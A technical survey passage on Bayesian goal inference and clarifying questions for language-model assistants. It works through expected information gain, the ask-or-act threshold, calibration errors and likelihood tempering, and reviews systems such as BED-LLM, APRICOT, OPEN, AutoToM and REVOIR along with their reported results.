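The expected information gain of a question is the average reduction in uncertainty about the goal that its answer should bring. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

$$H[P] = -\sum_x P(x)\,\log_2 P(x)$$

For a question *q* with possible answers *a*, there are two ways to write the gain:

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H[P(g)] - \sum_a P(a \mid q)\,H[P(g \mid a, q)]$$

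$$\text{EIG}(q) = H[P(a \mid q)] - \sum_g P(g)\,H[P(a \mid g, q)]$$

The upper formula is the present uncertainty about the goal minus the average uncertainty that will remain after the answer. The lower one is the uncertainty about the answer minus the part that would remain if the assistant knew the goal. They give the same number if all the probabilities come from one joint distribution, which a language model does not reliably provide. In the earlier cocoa and noodles example, "sweet or savoury?" is worth 0.40 bits if the assistant builds the joint distribution starting from the goal and 0.46 bits if it starts from the answer.

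Suppose a traveller wants either a cheap flight or a fast one, and a question will reveal which. At even odds, the answer gives 1 bit of information on average. At 95 to 5 it gives only about 0.29 bits, because one answer is already very likely. If the odds are really even and an overconfident model puts them at 95 to 5, the question looks less informative than it is. The assistant may then ask about something less important first, such as seats, if it thinks there is a 70% chance that the traveller wants a window seat and so expects 0.88 bits from the answer.

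Errors in the likelihood can make a question seem more informative than it is. Suppose the assistant considers the traveller's two possible goals equally likely, offers a cheap flight and a fast flight, and watches which they pick. The choice gives an expected 0.87 bits of information about the goal if people choose as reliably as the earlier assistant assumed (β = 4), but only 0.16 bits if they choose as erratically as they really did (β = 1).

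### The price of a wrong probability

Information gain isn't enough to decide whether a question is worth the person's time. Suppose acting on the right goal has a reward of 1, acting on the wrong one has a reward of −1, and asking a question that fully reveals the goal reduces the reward by 0.3. If the leading goal has probability *p*, acting on it has an expected reward of *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. Asking first always gives 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so it is better whenever *p* is below 0.85.

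| True probability | Model's probability | Assistant's choice | Average payoff | Payoff of the better choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.95 | Acts | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | Asks | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | Asks | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | Acts | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |

An error does harm only if it moves the probability across the 0.85 threshold, so average calibration error is a poor guide to how much harm a model will do. Overconfidence can also do more harm than underconfidence. A needless question loses at most 0.3, while an unwarranted action loses 0.7 if the goal had an even chance of being right and 1.7 if it was certainly wrong.

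Errors in updating have the same effects. Suppose the assistant starts from even odds and the evidence should raise a goal's probability to 0.70. An update slope of 2.1 would push it past the 0.85 threshold for acting, so the assistant would act too soon. If the evidence should raise the probability to 0.95, any slope below about 0.59 would leave it short of 0.85, and the assistant would ask a question it doesn't need to ask.

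The threshold itself depends on the stakes. If a wrong action pays −*L* and a question costs *c*, asking is better whenever

$$p < 1 - \frac{c}{1+L}.$$

With *L* = 1 and *c* = 0.3, the threshold is the 0.85 above. With *L* = 9, perhaps because the ticket is expensive and not refundable, the threshold rises to 0.97, so an assistant that is 95% sure should ask.

Decision theorists define the value of information as the expected payoff after hearing the answer minus the expected payoff of acting now. It can be zero even when the answer is informative. In the small flight example, thrifty and balanced travellers would both pick flight D in round two, so finding out which of the two a traveller is would not change that recommendation. An imperfect answer can also be too weak to change the action. If answers are right 90% of the time and the assistant is 95% sure of a goal, a contrary answer still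 leaves it 68% sure, so it would act the same way. If the true probability of that goal is 0.70, the same question raises the expected payoff from 0.40 to 0.80, which is more than the 0.3 penalty for asking.

Calibration matters much less when mistakes are easy to undo. Suppose the person can correct a wrong action for a total penalty of 0.3, the same as for asking a question. Acting first is at least as good as asking, however likely the action is to be wrong, because the assistant incurs the penalty only when it is wrong.

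### BED-LLM: equal weights on filtered guesses

BED-LLM, the system that Choudhury and colleagues built, chooses questions by expected information gain but takes only some of its probabilities from the language model. Each turn goes like this:

1. The model proposes a varied batch of hypotheses that fit the conversation so far. In 20 Questions the program aims for at least 15.
2. For each hypothesis, the program reads off how probable the person's past answers would be. If any of them has a probability below 0.2, it discards the hypothesis. Hypotheses that survived the previous turn stay on the list if they also fit the latest answer.
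3. The program gives all the remaining hypotheses the same weight.
4. The model proposes up to 15 questions, each with a fixed set of answers.
5. The program computes the expected information gain of each question from the model's answer probabilities, and asks the best one.

It uses the lower formula for the gain, so it needs the model's uncertainty only about short answers. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the calculation with made-up numbers for a game in which the player has to identify a famous man born in the 20th century.

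| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the person were known | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The answer to the question about metal is unpredictable, but it would be almost as unpredictable if the player already knew who the man was. A method that scores questions only by how unpredictable their answers are would rate this one nearly as highly as the question about Europe.

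Choudhury and colleagues distrust the model's distribution over hypotheses because it is too narrow and not always consistent with earlier answers. When they drew 200 independent guesses after a few answers, most were one of a handful of famous people, such as Vincent van Gogh. In another game, GPT-4o-mini was told that the person was male and still proposed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. Both problems grew worse as conversations got longer. The researchers suggest that models have difficulty combining many unrelated facts about one person, and that their training data contains little information about an individual user.

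Equal weights protect the assistant from this overconfidence, but they also discard evidence. If the person's answer has a probability of 0.9 under one of two equally likely hypotheses and 0.3 under the other, Bayes' rule would give odds of three to one, while BED-LLM leaves them even. Equal weights are therefore reasonable for choosing the next question but poor for deciding when to stop. In 20 Questions, BED-LLM guesses when one hypothesis is left or after 20 turns.

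Choudhury and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 miscellaneous things, with a language model answering the questions. BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with simply prompting the model to ask a good question. The table gives the success rates for GPT-4o, including versions with one component changed.

| Version | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
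|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompting | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| Uncertainty about the answer only | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| Joint distribution built answer first | 70% | 55% | 26% |
| Model picks from the same kind of question list by judgment | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Model's own beliefs, without the filter | 25% | 52% | 19% |

The version without the filter shows the effect of poor probabilities most clearly, because it computes information gain correctly but from the model's raw distribution over hypotheses. It did worse than simple prompting in 11 of the 18 combinations of six models and three sets of targets. Evidently, choosing questions by information gain can produce worse questions than simple prompting when the underlying probabilities are poor.

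The gains were smaller for film preferences, where each hypothesis was a paragraph about someone's taste. The program asked five multiple-choice questions and then recommended ten films, which the language model playing the user rated. BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than those from simple prompting, most clearly when the questioner and the simulated user came from different model families. Choosing questions only by how uncertain their answers were brought no improvement. This fits the example about metal, since answers to questions about taste are often hard to predict even for someone who knows the person well.

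### What other systems take from the model

*Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) uses binary judgments from a language model to infer which of ten listed products a simulated shopper wants. The program gives each product an equal prior. GPT-4 then judges whether a yes-or-no answer is consistent with each product's description, and the likelihood is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Across 150 shopping tasks, the program found the right product more often after three questions than simple prompting did after four.

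However, once a product is given a likelihood of zero, later answers cannot restore it. If GPT-4 wrongly judged the true product inconsistent with 5% of answers, and its errors were independent, the true product would have a 19% chance of being eliminated within four questions.

*APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) uses graded likelihoods. A robot has to put groceries in a refrigerator the way its owner likes, after seeing two demonstrations. A language model writes five preferences that fit the demonstrations, and each gets a prior of one fifth. To compute the likelihood, the program has a model answer as an owner with a given preference and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". It then updates the priors using Bayes' rule.

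APRICOT also decides when to stop asking questions by comparing the plans the robot could carry out. For each plan and each candidate preference, it calculates how far the plan falls short of the best available plan for that preference. It stops asking when some plan's expected shortfall is at most 0.07. Suppose a plan is perfect under preference A, but under preference B it puts 20% fewer items in the right place than the best plan would. If B has a probability of 0.5, the expected shortfall is 0.10 and the robot asks another question. If B has a probability of 0.3, the expected shortfall is 0.06 and the robot starts work. Overconfident likelihoods would lower B's probability too quickly, so the robot would start work too soon.

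On 100 simulated cases, APRICOT identified the right preference 58% of the time with an average of 2.15 questions. A language model that managed the whole conversation was right 39% of the time and asked more than three times as many questions. An accuracy of 58% is still low for a system that decides when to stop asking questions. Wang and colleagues assume that one of the five candidate preferences is equivalent to the owner's true preference, and the stopping rule cannot detect when this assumption is false.

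OPEN, the system in Handa, Gal and colleagues' *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024), predicts which news articles a person would rather read without taking any probabilities from the language model. GPT-4 names ten features of articles, such as whether they discuss science, and ranks them by importance. The program then sets a prior over how much the person likes or dislikes each feature, centred on zero and wider for features that GPT-4 ranked higher. The ranking therefore affects which features are expected to matter, but not whether the person is expected to like them. The likelihood comes from a fixed formula for noisy choice, of the same kind as in the flight example. The program picks the pair of options with the highest expected information gain, and GPT-4 turns it into a readable question.

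| System | Goals on the list | Prior | Likelihood | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BED-LLM | Proposed by the model, then filtered | Equal | Model's answer probabilities | Language models |
| *Active Preference Inference* | Ten given products | Equal | Model's judgment, 0 or 1 | GPT-4 |
| APRICOT | Five preferences written by the model | Equal | Model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" | A language model |
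| OPEN | Weights on ten features named by the model | Width from the model's ranking | Fixed formula | About 40 people per condition |

None of them uses the model's own probabilities as the prior over goals.

Only OPEN was tested with real people, who answered questions for five minutes and then chose between articles in 15 pairs. OPEN's predictions improved faster than those of systems that relied on GPT-4 to ask the questions, make the predictions or both. The advantage in prediction is the easiest to interpret because the Bayesian program and GPT-4 were given the same questions and answers. The program predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did from reading the conversation, which suggests that GPT-4 made poor use of evidence it already had. The wording of the questions also affected the predictions, which were considerably worse when people had to interpret the lists of features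 themselves.

OPEN can ask only about pairs of options, though. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions worked far better than questions about pairs, but OPEN's formula cannot use free-form answers.

### Asking without explicit probabilities

GATE, the simplest alternative, keeps no list of goals. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-4 to ask informative questions. One version asked open-ended questions, another asked yes-or-no questions, and a third invented examples for the person to judge. The study had 388 participants and three topics: which articles someone would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept.

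After five minutes of conversation, GPT-4 predicted participants' answers to new cases better than before on all three topics, although for email addresses the improvement was significant only with invented examples. Final predictions were better with GATE than with participants' own written descriptions in 6 of 10 comparisons. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu", so people's statements about their preferences are also noisy evidence.

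These results show that a prompted model can ask useful questions, but they are weak evidence of whether its final probabilities were calibrated. The score was the average probability that GPT-4 gave to the participant's actual answer. This is equivalent to scoring the absolute difference between the predicted probability and the actual answer, which rewards exaggerated confidence. GATE also has no rule for when to stop asking questions, because a time limit ended each conversation.

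### Asking and acting in newer models

Newer systems compare the value of a question with the penalty for asking it. In Dong and colleagues' method, a program prompts a model for the probabilities of the possible goals, has it simulate each answer to a question, and prompts it for the probabilities again given that answer. The program asks the question only if the expected improvement exceeds the penalty. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this method matched or beat the best alternatives in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty. The alternatives included confidence thresholds that the researchers had tuned by hand for each combination.

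Incoherent probabilities can distort this calculation. Suppose the model assigns a goal a probability of 0.70, then raises it to 0.80 after either answer to an irrelevant question because the conversation is longer. With the payoffs above, the expected payoff seems to rise from 0.40 to 0.60, so the program would ask the question even if doing so reduced its payoff by up to 0.20. The martingale property rules out such a predictable increase for a Bayesian.

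Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also use the value of information, and they allow for users who can correct the assistant afterwards. Their program, REVOIR, keeps a few hypotheses about the user's intent, and the language model weights them by how well they fit the conversation. On ambiguous factual questions, they compared REVOIR with a rule that used the same type of belief but asked until the uncertainty fell below a fitted threshold, and with a version that maximised information gain. With GPT-5.4-mini, both were about as accurate as REVOIR when the assistant's answer ended the conversation, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Many unnecessary questions can therefore come from the decision rule, even if the probabilities are no worse.

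In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when its prompt included examples of other users. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR with Llama 3.1 8B asked fewer questions and relied on the corrections, while the other methods asked more.

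Models left to decide when to ask for clarification tend to ask too little about the user's intent. On the same factual questions, GPT-5.4-mini rarely asked for clarification once its reasoning effort was above the low setting, and its answers improved little. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think the extra reasoning went into composing a better answer to one interpretation of the question. In the placement task from *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on fewer than 4% of turns, and GPT-5.5 on 6% to 9%. Overconfidence about the goal or a habit of answering rather than asking could explain these results, but neither study varied the models' calibration to find out.

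A model's decision to ask for help can depend only loosely on its confidence. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 2,291 multiple-choice questions, which they could either answer or give up points to consult an expert about. A correct answer earned one point. The researchers measured each model's confidence separately and corrected its calibration to determine when asking was worthwhile.

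The models asked more when they were less confident. With no penalty for waiting, they consulted the expert on 38% to 98% of the tenth of questions they were least sure about, and on 0% to 52% of the tenth they were surest about. But they almost ignored the value of the help. Raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased asking by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the change ranged from −4 to +6. At the highest penalty, even a correct expert answer left the model with at most −0.5 points, while answering wrongly without help scored 0. The models still asked in 21% to 94% of cases. In a wider check of 46 models, 16 clearly asked more than half the time at that penalty.

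In another experiment, You and colleagues kept the models' and the expert's answers fixed and had a program choose between them by expected score. The program earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. It did just as well when it used the model's average accuracy instead of its confidence on each question, so the gain in that task came from weighing accuracy against price. Goal inference may differ because some requests are clear and others are very vague, and a single average would lead the assistant to treat them alike.

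These results show that calibration is not a complete remedy, but they don't measure its effect. A direct test would take one assistant with a fixed rule for asking, distort its probabilities over users' goals by known amounts, and count the extra questions and wrong actions. You et al. instead kept the confidence estimates fixed and varied the prices, while Nguyen-Hien et al. compared different decision rules.

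### Setting a threshold from data

Many systems ask a clarifying question whenever uncertainty passes a fixed level. *CLAIM* (2026) measures the entropy of the model's answers, uses a cut-off of 0.45 for every dataset, and combines this with a language model's judgment of whether the request is complete. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has an agent rate the uncertainty of a request from 0 to 1 and instructs it to ask if the rating reaches a set threshold.

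A fixed entropy cut-off can lead to the wrong decision even if the probabilities are right. If one goal has probability 0.90 and another has 0.10, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If the remaining 0.10 is instead spread evenly over ten goals, the entropy is 0.80 bits. With the payoffs above, acting is equally good in both cases, but a cut-off of 0.6 bits would make the assistant act in the first case and ask in the second.

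Conformal prediction sets the threshold from past cases and doesn't require the model's probabilities to be calibrated. *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of ambiguous kitchen tasks, describes its use in KnowNo, a 2023 method for robots. KnowNo keeps a set of options that contains the right one with a probability the designer chooses. If only one option is left, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks.

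In a standard version, the designer collects 99 past requests with known goals and records the probability the model gave to each true goal. To include the true goal 90% of the time, the program uses the tenth-lowest of these probabilities as its cut-off and keeps every goal that reaches it. The true goal of a new request is equally likely to rank anywhere among all 100, so it falls below the cut-off at most 10% of the time.

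Suppose conformal prediction keeps only goals with a probability of at least 0.20. If the probabilities are 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, one goal remains and the assistant acts. If they are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, two remain and it asks. An overconfident model sometimes gives the true goal a very low probability, so its cut-off might be 0.03. With probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, two goals then remain, and the assistant asks even though the model is 95% sure. Under conformal prediction, overconfidence therefore leads the assistant to ask more questions rather than make more mistakes.

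The guarantee covers all requests together, so the error rate can be higher among those on which the assistant acts. If the assistant acts on half of all requests and every miss falls in that half, 20% of its actions will be wrong. With the payoffs above, it should ask whenever the chance of error is more than 15%. The designer also picks the 90% without calculating how much harm a mistake does or how much a question inconveniences the user.

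The past requests must resemble the new ones, and their true goals must be on the list. Wang and colleagues note that the method needs a varied set of calibration cases, which would have been hard to collect for their refrigerator task.

*Conf-Gen* (2026) extends the guarantee to whole conversations. A language model scores how ambiguous the user's request still is after each clarification, and the chatbot answers once the score is low enough, with the threshold set from past conversations. This ensures, with at least the chosen probability, that the chatbot has asked enough questions before it answers. A chatbot could easily achieve this by always asking as many questions as possible, but in tests on an existing set of clarification dialogues, this one sometimes asked fewer. "Enough" means that the final request is labeled unambiguous in the dataset, but a request can be unambiguous to a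 reader and still leave out something the user cares about.

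## Doing the Bayesian calculation outside the model

BED-LLM, APRICOT and OPEN each take some inputs from a language model and do the rest of the calculation in a program, while GATE leaves everything to the model. Anyone designing an assistant that infers goals faces the same choice. One view is that the model should only propose goals and estimate how likely each remark or action is under each goal, and a program should apply Bayes' rule. The other is that the model should read the conversation and update by itself, after training if necessary.

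A program that applies Bayes' rule always follows it, so it reaches the same posterior whatever order independent remarks arrive in, and the early ones still count. The program is also easy to inspect. If an assistant wrongly concludes that a traveller wants a cheap flight, the designer can find the remark that moved the odds in the stored likelihoods. The designer can also replace the prior without retraining anything.

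But someone has to state the structure of the problem for the program, including which goals are possible, whether they can change, and which remarks depend on one another. Qiu and colleagues point out that such programs are useful only where someone can do this. The program also treats every number it receives as correct.

A model that updates in context doesn't need an explicit probabilistic structure. If a customer says "ignore what I said about the price", the model can reinterpret the earlier remarks, whereas a simple Bayesian program has already multiplied their likelihoods into the posterior. The models that Qiu and colleagues trained on flight choices also got better at choosing products, and they handled erratic choices better than the exact Bayesian program they learned from.

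### Scoring actions under each goal and belief

Much of the work on the program route comes from research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others want and believe. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 600 questions about simulated people looking for things in an apartment, each with two possible answers. In one question, Mary opens a kitchen cabinet that contains a bag of chips, then closes it without taking anything, so she is more likely to be looking for a condiment bottle than for chips.

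People act on their beliefs as well as their goals. Someone who wants wine will open the fridge only if they think there might be wine inside. Jin and colleagues' planner, BIP-ALM, therefore compares combinations of a goal and a belief:

1. It converts the video and text into a list of objects, their locations and the person's actions.
2. It works out what the person could have seen, and so what they would have believed at each earlier step.
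3. A small language model gives the probability of each action under each combination of goal and belief. Jin and colleagues had fine-tuned this model on the actions of simulated people.
4. A program multiplies the probabilities and picks the more likely combination.

In simplified form, with *a* for the actions and *b* for the beliefs, the program computes

$$\frac{P(g_1,b_1 \mid a)}{P(g_2,b_2 \mid a)} = \frac{P(b_1)}{P(b_2)} \times \prod_t \frac{P(a_t \mid g_1,b_{1,t})}{P(a_t \mid g_2,b_{2,t})}.$$

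With Llama 2 as the small model, BIP-ALM answered 76.7% of the questions correctly. GPT-4V, a much larger model that answered directly, scored 44.0%, and people scored 93.0%. On questions like the one about Mary, GPT-4V was right only 4% of the time. Jin and colleagues think it answered as if the person wanted something in the container they had just opened.

A model can evidently supply useful likelihoods for a question it can't answer directly. Llama 2 scored 50.3%, no better than guessing, when it answered from the text alone, but the planner scored 70.5% using Llama 2's likelihoods. Part of the gain came from fine-tuning, though the planner also beat GPT-4 when it used small models without fine-tuning. However, a question with two options tests only whether the final ratio is above or below one. If the correct ratio is 3, estimates of 1.1 and 1,000 both count as correct. Jin and colleagues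 attribute some of the planner's mistakes to inaccurate action likelihoods.

In BIP-ALM, people decided in advance which variables matter. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, left this to GPT-4o as well. The model chooses which mental states to consider, proposes a few possible values for each, and estimates every conditional probability, and a program then computes the posterior. If the answer is too uncertain, the program adds another variable or looks further back in time. It scores each structure by

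$$U = -H[P(\text{answer})] - c \times (\text{number of hidden variables}),$$

where *H* is the entropy in natural logarithms and *c* is a small penalty for complexity.

In one example, a florist sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them while she isn't looking, and she starts to arrange them. The program must infer whether she believes they are fresh. Its initial structure leaves out her goal and her action, and gives a probability of 0.50 that she does. The structure's score is −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733, below the threshold of −0.693, so the program adds her goal and her action. These are evidence about her belief because a florist who wants a beautiful bouquet would be unlikely to use roses she believed were damaged.

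Across five sets of theory-of-mind questions, AutoToM scored 80.9% and GPT-4o alone scored 63.4%. On MMToM-QA, AutoToM scored 75.5% and GPT-4o scored 44.0%. Structures specified by hand scored only slightly higher than AutoToM overall, at 82.7%.

The scoring rule rewards certainty whether or not it is justified. In the florist example, a structure with a penalty of 0.04 would pass as soon as either answer reached a probability of about 0.64. If GPT-4o exaggerates a likelihood, the answer looks more certain, and the program is more likely to accept the structure and stop searching. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the likelihoods can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar, as goals often are. Their accuracy scores don't show whether the posteriors were calibrated. *BayesAgent* (Huang, 2026) reports better calibration from a related system. In that system, a model reasons in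 words about how the variables depend on one another, and numerical Bayesian inference then refines the posterior.

### Separate estimates and exact arithmetic

Unlike direct prompting, these planners ask the model about each hypothesis separately and do the arithmetic in code. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) tests how much the arithmetic matters. Seven models inferred an agent's food preferences from its choice among three restaurants, each of which might be closed. If the agent walks towards the Japanese restaurant, sees that it is closed and goes back to the Chinese one, it probably likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second.

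In the full version, the model estimated how likely each move was under one set of preferences at a time, and a program computed the posterior. In another version, the model received the table of likelihoods and computed the posterior itself. The posteriors correlated significantly with those of an exact Bayesian observer for all seven models when the program computed them, but only for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B when the models did the calculation themselves.

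The two versions worked about equally well for GPT-4o. But when Gelpí and colleagues asked the models only to think step by step and give a posterior, no model's answers correlated significantly with the exact posteriors. GPT-4o's improvement therefore came from breaking the problem into parts rather than from the program's arithmetic. Reasoning models from 2026 make almost exact updates when the prompt gives them the likelihoods, so exact arithmetic is now a weak reason to use a program with a strong model.

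Asking about each hypothesis separately also helped with choices that people make for reasons other than taste. In another of Gelpí and colleagues' scenarios, an office worker who likes Thai and Indian food eats something else on three of four occasions, because she is ill or has few options. Their method gave her true tastes a probability of 37%. A model that inferred her tastes directly from her meals gave them 5%, and gave 62% to a liking for plain or comfort food. To apply Bayes' rule, the program had to compare the text describing what she ate with a list of six actions the model had predicted, so the result still depended on a rough judgment about language.

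### Recommendations from stated beliefs

Qiu and colleagues left all the updating to the model but moved a different step, the choice of flight, into a program. After each round of the flight task, they asked the model about the traveller's preferences, for instance "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" For open models, they read the beliefs from the token probabilities of the five ratings. The program then used these beliefs to recommend a flight by the same rule as the Bayesian Assistant.

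| Model | Accuracy when the model chooses | Accuracy when the program chooses from the model's stated beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, untrained | 37% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 38% | 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, untrained | 37% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 42% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51% | 57% |
| Gemma, Bayesian teaching | 76% | 72% |
| Llama, Bayesian teaching | 75% | 72% |
| Qwen, Bayesian teaching | 68% | 36% |

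The program raised accuracy by 6 to 11 points for four of the five models that had no special training. They still fell far short of the Bayesian Assistant's 81%, so their stated beliefs must have been poor too. Giving Gemma the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs hardly improved its own recommendations, but the program's accuracy rose to 62% when it used the beliefs Gemma then stated.

The method of asking also affected the program's accuracy, which fell from 48% to 41% when Gemma had to write out a probability for each rating. The program assumes that a traveller's preferences for different features are independent. This doesn't harm a single recommendation, which depends only on the average weight for each feature, but it could cause errors if the program then updated the beliefs about those preferences itself.

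Bayesian teaching reversed the result, so that Gemma and Llama chose slightly better by themselves than the program did from their stated beliefs. When Tsvilodub and colleagues instead decoded the beliefs from Gemma's activations, an exact program still had a small advantage. Qwen chose far better by itself than the program did, because training had greatly improved its recommendations but left its stated beliefs about as uninformative as before. Adding the program after training would therefore lose almost everything Qwen had learned.

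### Explicit and written updates in forecasting

The most direct comparison of the two routes for updating uses forecasts of real events. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) built an agent that answers yes-or-no questions about the future by searching the web for up to ten steps. As it searches, the model writes down a new probability and a summary of the evidence for and against. Murphy calls this "Bayesian-inspired" because nothing makes the probabilities obey Bayes' rule.

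He then replayed the same search results through an explicit Bayesian update. Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical each result would be if the answer turned out to be yes, and in a separate request how typical it would be if the answer turned out to be no. Calling these ratings *r*<sub>yes</sub> and *r*<sub>no</sub>, the update is

$$\text{final log-odds} = \text{prior log-odds} + \alpha \sum_t \log\frac{r_{\text{yes},t}+0.5}{r_{\text{no},t}+0.5}.$$

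Ratings of 8 and 4, for example, give a likelihood ratio of 8.5/4.5, or 1.9. The exponent α controls how much the evidence counts. The evidence has its full weight when α is 1, and the program ignores it when α is 0.

The table shows some of the versions Murphy tried. The Brier Index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50.

| Update | Best α | Brier Index | Calibration error |
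|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | – | 70.4 | 0.083 |
| None (prior only) | – | 63.1 | 0.117 |
| Ratings of the full text | 0.05 | 63.1 | 0.114 |
| The same, given the query and all earlier results | 0 | 63.1 | 0.117 |
| The same, given the query and the agent's evidence summary | 0.35 | 64.9 | 0.097 |
| Ratings of a short summary, given the query, evidence summary and earlier summaries | 0.35 | 65.7 | 0.103 |

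The best explicit update improved on the prior by only about a third as much as the written updates did. Murphy chose each α on the same 80 questions he used for scoring, which gave the explicit updates an advantage, but they still did worse. In the version with all the earlier results, the best α was 0, so none of the nonzero weights he tried for the ratings improved the forecasts.

The ratings are probably a large part of the problem. Ratings from 0 to 10 need not be proportional to probabilities, and the scale limits how much a single result can change the odds. The most extreme pair of ratings, 10 and 0, multiplies the odds by 21, or by only 2.9 when α is 0.35. Some evidence should change the odds by more than that. In an example from a different set of questions, the agent had to forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. It raised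 its probability from 5% to 65%, which multiplies the odds by 35, after finding that the US president had ordered the change and Google Maps had adopted it.

Written updates also let an agent reconsider old evidence, whereas a program that updates once per search result has no step for doing so. In the same example, the agent lowered its probability from 65% to 28% just before submitting its forecast, without any new search result. It had put together earlier clues that the site used static map images, which take a long time to replace. The revision was in the right direction, since the site did not make the change in time. But this advantage is unreliable, as the agent missed the point about static images in its other four runs, and the average forecast was 57%.

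Asking the model directly for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio worked less well than using the ratings. The answers were too large and often had the wrong sign.

The result is evidence against this way of getting likelihoods rather than against Bayes' rule, because no other update could have a better expected Brier score if the prior and likelihoods were correct. Goal inference may be an easier case, because a person's remark is short and language models have seen many remarks, whereas the average search result was over 7,000 characters long. Some of the gap may also be because the ratings came from a smaller model than the one behind Murphy's main forecasts. When Potash compared direct answers with answers assembled from parts, which were closer to the truth depended on the model.

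Designers who let the model update its own beliefs may still want it to write them down. When Murphy removed the written probability and summary, leaving only the search history, the Brier Index fell by 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 with Gemini 3 Flash. It hardly changed with GPT-5.4.

### How errors multiply, and what tempering can fix

Bayes' rule multiplies likelihood ratios, so it also multiplies their errors. Suppose each of five independent remarks should triple the odds of a goal, but the model gives a likelihood ratio of 4 instead of 3. Starting from even odds, the program reaches 4<sup>5</sup>, or 1,024 to one, when the correct answer is 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243 to one. The program applies the model's likelihoods exactly, but its update slope measured against the true likelihoods is log 4 / log 3, or 1.26.

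Both of those posteriors are above 99%, so the error might not change a decision. The same overstatement does more harm when the evidence is weak. Suppose five remarks are unrelated to the goal, so each has a true ratio of 1, but the model again overstates each ratio by a third. The odds reach 4.2 to one, and the assistant is 81% sure of a goal for which it has no evidence. Random errors are less dangerous because they partly cancel. After *n* remarks, the typical error in the log-odds is proportional to √*n* if the errors are random, and to *n* if they are consistent.

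The usual remedy is likelihood tempering, which raises every likelihood to a power α before applying Bayes' rule, as Murphy did. The designer chooses the α that gives the best log score on conversations with people whose goals are known, then tests the correction on conversations with different people. In the example with five informative remarks, the right α is log 3 / log 4, or 0.79, which turns each ratio of 4 back into 3. Fitting α takes little data because it is a single number, but for the same reason it can correct only one kind of error.

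| Error in the likelihoods | Example | Effect of tempering |
|---|---|---|
| All log-ratios too large by the same factor | Each ratio is 4 and should be 3 | An α of 0.79 corrects them |
| Errors of different sizes | Two ratios are both 4 and should be 2 and 8 | They remain equal to each other |
| Wrong direction | A ratio is 1/2 and should be 2 | It stays below 1 for any positive α |
| Repeated remarks | Five remarks may be copies or new evidence | Five copies need an α of 1/5, and five independent remarks need 1 |
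| Wrongly ruling out a goal | The true goal has a likelihood of 0 | It stays at 0 |

Tempering doesn't affect the prior either, and it can't add a goal that is missing from the list. Like the update slope, the best α may change over a long conversation.

### Should agent orchestration be Bayes-consistent?

Papamarkou and 29 co-authors defend the program route in a position paper from May 2026, *Position*. They are concerned with orchestration, the part of an AI system that decides which model or tool to call, when to ask a person and when to stop. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

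1. These are decisions under uncertainty, in which mistakes and further enquiries both have costs.
2. Bayesian decision theory says how to make such decisions coherently, given probabilities for whatever matters to the decision.
3. A language model's token probabilities are not those probabilities, and its updates in context often depart from Bayes' rule.
4. Making the model itself fully Bayesian is still impractical.
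5. A separate controller should therefore hold the probabilities, treat the model's messages as evidence and choose the actions.

In one example, a team wants to know whether a memory leak, a timing fault or a change in an outside service caused an outage. Several AI agents inspect the logs and the recent code changes. The controller updates the probability of each cause after every message, then decides whether to consult another agent or call an engineer. Each agent has its own exponent α, so consistently unreliable agents count for less.

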